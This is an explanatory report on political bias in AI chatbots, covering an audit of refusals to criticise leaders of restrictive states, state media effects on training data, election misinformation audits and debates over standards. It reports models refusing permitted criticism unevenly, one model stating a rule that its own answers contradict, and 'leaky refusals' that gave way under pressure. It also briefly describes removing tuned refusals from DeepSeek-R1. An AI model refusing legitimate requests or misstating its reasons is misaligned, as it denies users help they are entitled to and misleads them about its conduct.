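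The Board tested ten tuned models from six companies in March 2026. It chose five countries that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five places that have no such laws or do not enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place, it wrote seven requests about each of four targets, such as a named leader or the government in general. It sent every request to each model five times and collected 13,524 replies. All the requests were in English and came from an internet address in Australia, where such criticism is legal.

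| Share of requests refused | Permissive places | Restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Protest flyers and satirical limericks | 14% | 34% |
| Yes-or-no opinions | 41% | 41% |
| Satire or arguments in favour of violence | 94% | 92% |

A reply to a request for criticism counted as a refusal if it praised the target or stayed neutral. The odds of a refusal to write a flyer or limerick were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive countries (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 27), after adjusting for differences between models, countries and targets. The interval is wide partly because the study covered only ten places.

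Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a flyer against Donald Trump and one against King Charles III in all five attempts. It refused all five times for Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand and the Saudi crown prince. When it refused to criticise Turkey's president, it cited a rule that "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", which its other answers contradict.

The averages are more reliable than most of the figures for single models, because the report is inconsistent about which models some figures belong to. For example, according to the text, Gemini 3 Flash never refused to write a flyer or limerick, but one table gives it a refusal rate of 25% for Taiwan. The Board tested the models through cloud services with the extra safety filters switched off, so the results describe the models themselves and may not match what people see in a chatbot app.

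The models were also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government than against a permissive one. The reason was sometimes the risk of protesting rather than sympathy with the government. Of the 232 answers that advised against protest in restrictive countries, 57% mentioned risk in their written reasoning, compared with 12% of the 145 such answers for permissive ones. A warning that protesting in Thailand could lead to prison may be sound advice for someone there, but it doesn't justify refusing to write a flyer for someone in Australia.

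### Training text or tuning?

The Board says it cannot determine the cause. It suggests that weak associations learned from training text may explain some of the differences between countries, and that tuning, which has a much stronger effect, more likely caused the more consistent behaviour.

Tuning is almost certainly part of the cause, because clear refusals come mostly from tuning. Grok 4 Fast refused none of the flyers and limericks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% of those about restrictive countries. Companies gather much of their pre-training text from the same public web, so a gap that large is more likely to come from their tuning than from their pre-training data.

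Tuning alone does not easily explain why the same model would treat two kings differently, unless its developer wrote a rule to that effect. The Board found no sign of such a rule. Web text and tuning together are a more plausible explanation, because web text describes criticism of Thailand's king as a crime and tuning teaches models to be cautious about anything illegal or dangerous. Gemini 3 Pro's refusals fit this account, since some mentioned Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy. But as the Board warns, a model's stated reasons are not reliable evidence of what caused its answer.

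Taiwan protects free speech well, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. The refusals may therefore depend on how controversial a subject is rather than on local law as such.

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence about training text. In six studies, the researchers first looked for state-coordinated media in open training collections, then ran pre-training experiments, and finally audited commercial models. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a pre-training experiment of this kind, in which further pre-training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government. Because the researchers chose the text, this is much better evidence of cause than a comparison of finished products.

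In the commercial models, Waight and colleagues found that questions in Chinese produced more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions than the same questions in English. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports, for example, that ChatGPT said China is not generally considered a democracy when asked in English, but said it depends on the definition when asked in Chinese. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots. Government control of newspapers apparently influences them anyway, because developers train on what the newspapers publish.

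This influence has limits. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment with the ratings company NewsGuard, found that popular chatbots mostly pushed back against false stories spread by foreign states. They did better than ordinary search engines, though the AI summaries at the top of search results did worse. A model that rejects outright falsehoods can still have a slanted tone.

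### Wrong answers about voting

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI products with questions taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the October answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact. In 5.9% of answers, the error could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

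The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If each product gave the same number of answers, the other four (Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features) averaged about 7%.

Another audit found a similar error rate. In September, ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) rated about 12% of answers to general questions in English as inaccurate or outdated, close to the nonprofit's 13.9%. The share rises to 29% with incomplete answers, which were accurate but left out something useful. One model, Muse Spark, twice gave a date for the election that was a day late.

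Harmful or biased training text has little to do with chatbots' errors about voting. Voting deadlines change from one election to the next, so text gathered before an election is often out of date, and chatbots have to look the answer up. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), a *Washington Post* test of more than 3,000 guides, found that wrong answers often came from wrong websites, some of which also appeared to be AI-generated. Tuning can teach a model to prefer official sources or say it is unsure, but it can't supply the deadlines for future elections.

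Caution can also harm voters, who may miss a deadline if they get no answer or a wrong one. Gardner reports that 32% of the Spanish-language voting questions led to a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* reports the findings in McQue (2026), and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic objected that part of the research had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's answers there with those on the website and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved how Copilot handles election questions.

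NPR also ran a small test, asking five chatbots whom to vote for in New York. All five declined at first. When the reporter claimed to be in a hurry and asked again, four gave lists of candidates to a liberal voter and a conservative one, but not to an independent. Grok replied that it "can't and won't" choose for the user, then offered a quick list. A researcher on the nonprofit's study calls these "leaky refusals". Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told NPR that a rule against recommending candidates "has to work every time", but the mathematics of tuning suggests tuning is unlikely to achieve that.

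OpenAI replied that the experiment was designed to draw out a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said Claude's lists had only applied the criteria in the prompts, and that requests for voting advice made up about 0.01% of its US conversations in one week of September. This figure is useful because NPR's test could not show how common such requests are. But it does not cover questions about deadlines, and 0.01% of 100 million conversations would still be 10,000.

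Anthropic's first point raises a harder problem than error rates. If a voter states their views and asks which candidates share them, a list of names could be a failure of neutrality or the help the voter wanted. Auditors have to choose a standard before they can decide which it is.

### Who decides what counts as harmful or biased

Developers currently set most of the standards, through the rules they write and the raters they hire. The practical argument for leaving this to them is that they can test a rule, see how it fails and change it within days, and that customers who dislike the result can go elsewhere. But few customers can see the rules well enough to compare them, and a handful of companies dominate the market.

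Ball and Hackemann, who work on alignment, argue that their field is unintentionally building tools for censorship. A method that teaches a model to withhold bomb-making instructions works just as well for withholding information about a massacre that a government wants forgotten. These tools are, in increasing order of cost and depth, the instructions given to a product's model, tuning, and filters on the pre-training text.

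Their best evidence comes from China, where the internet regulator reportedly has companies prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Other developers use data in the same form to teach models to refuse requests for weapons. Some of their other examples depend less on alignment research. The Chinese model Yi-large replaced a finished answer critical of Xi with a refusal, which a simple keyword filter could have done. They also say that Musk deliberately had Grok realigned to promote claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, but xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions.

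A government can ban foreign models, as China has done, but a ban cannot shape what the permitted models tell people. Tuning can, which gives censors a new tool. Users can see when a model refuses to answer, but they may never notice that an answer is slanted. In the Oversight Board's audit, all 60 of the opinions that DeepSeek-V3.2 gave on China's leaders and institutions were favourable.

One advantage of shallow tuning is that it makes political censorship easier to remove. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes efforts to do this with DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public. Some developers trained it further on factual answers to the suppressed questions, and others edited its weights. Both groups reported fewer political refusals with most of the model's abilities intact. More durable tuning would help keep weapon instructions out of public models, but it would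 help censors just as much. Ball and Hackemann still oppose halting the research, because models without safeguards would help criminals and could harm vulnerable users. They propose outside audits and a wide choice of competing models.

Since August 2023, China's rules have required AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values" and have banned content that threatens national unity or state authority. They also ban ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information, which many Western companies restrict too. The best argument for the rules is that every society limits speech differently, and a national government has a better claim to set those limits than a foreign company. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could also spread a dangerous rumour quickly. But the rules also suppress criticism of the government that wrote them, so people have no safe way to argue that a limit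 is wrong.

In July 2025, President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told US agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Officials need accurate answers to factual questions, and taxpayers should not have to pay for a tool that its seller has secretly biased. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. Companies can still sell other models to the public. The order's weakness is that it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as the ideology to avoid, so a government with strong views on that subject decides what counts as neutral.

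A 2026 proposal from the Federal Trade Commission would also cover consumer products. According to The New Republic, it would treat steering a chatbot towards "undisclosed ideological objectives" as possible consumer fraud. An advantage of a disclosure rule is that nobody has to define neutrality, since a company could hold any view it disclosed. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the Commission's premise speculative and contrasts it with the real problem that the Oversight Board measured. Disclosure would also do little about a slant absorbed from state media, because the company would not know to disclose it.

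The Oversight Board favors international human rights law as the standard, which gives political speech especially strong protection. Nearly every state has formally accepted its principles, so it doesn't depend on the preferences of one company or government. Laws that punish criticism of a king clearly conflict with it, but it offers much less guidance on how blunt a chatbot should be or whether a chatbot should give political opinions at all.

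Tone may be better left to users. Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Global Norm*, argue that a single standard overrides real disagreement about what language is offensive, usually at the expense of minorities. They tested seven ways to adjust a small Llama model to each user's sensitivity without retraining it. All seven narrowed the gap between the toxicity of the model's replies and that of the replies each user had preferred, by 28% to 47%. The most effective method, which added guidance and examples to the prompt, was among the least personal because it mostly made replies milder for everyone. It also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test.

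Their measure of sensitivity is also doubtful. It averages the toxicity of the replies a user has rated, giving more weight to those the user disliked. Suppose one user sees replies with toxicity scores of 0.8 and 0 and rates both 50 out of 100. That user doesn't care about toxicity, but gets a sensitivity of 0.4. Another sees replies with scores of 0.1 and 0, and rates the first 0 and the second 100. That user objects strongly to even mild toxicity, but gets a sensitivity of only 0.1. The measure partly reflects which replies people happened to see, so asking them directly might work better.

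Users can reasonably choose how much swearing they want to read, but not whether a chatbot helps them threaten a neighbour, because the neighbour has no say in that choice. The public could instead set the rules on harm to other people. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a model. A vote gives a rule more legitimacy than a company's preference does, but a majority can vote to silence a minority, and 1,000 Americans don't represent users in Thailand.
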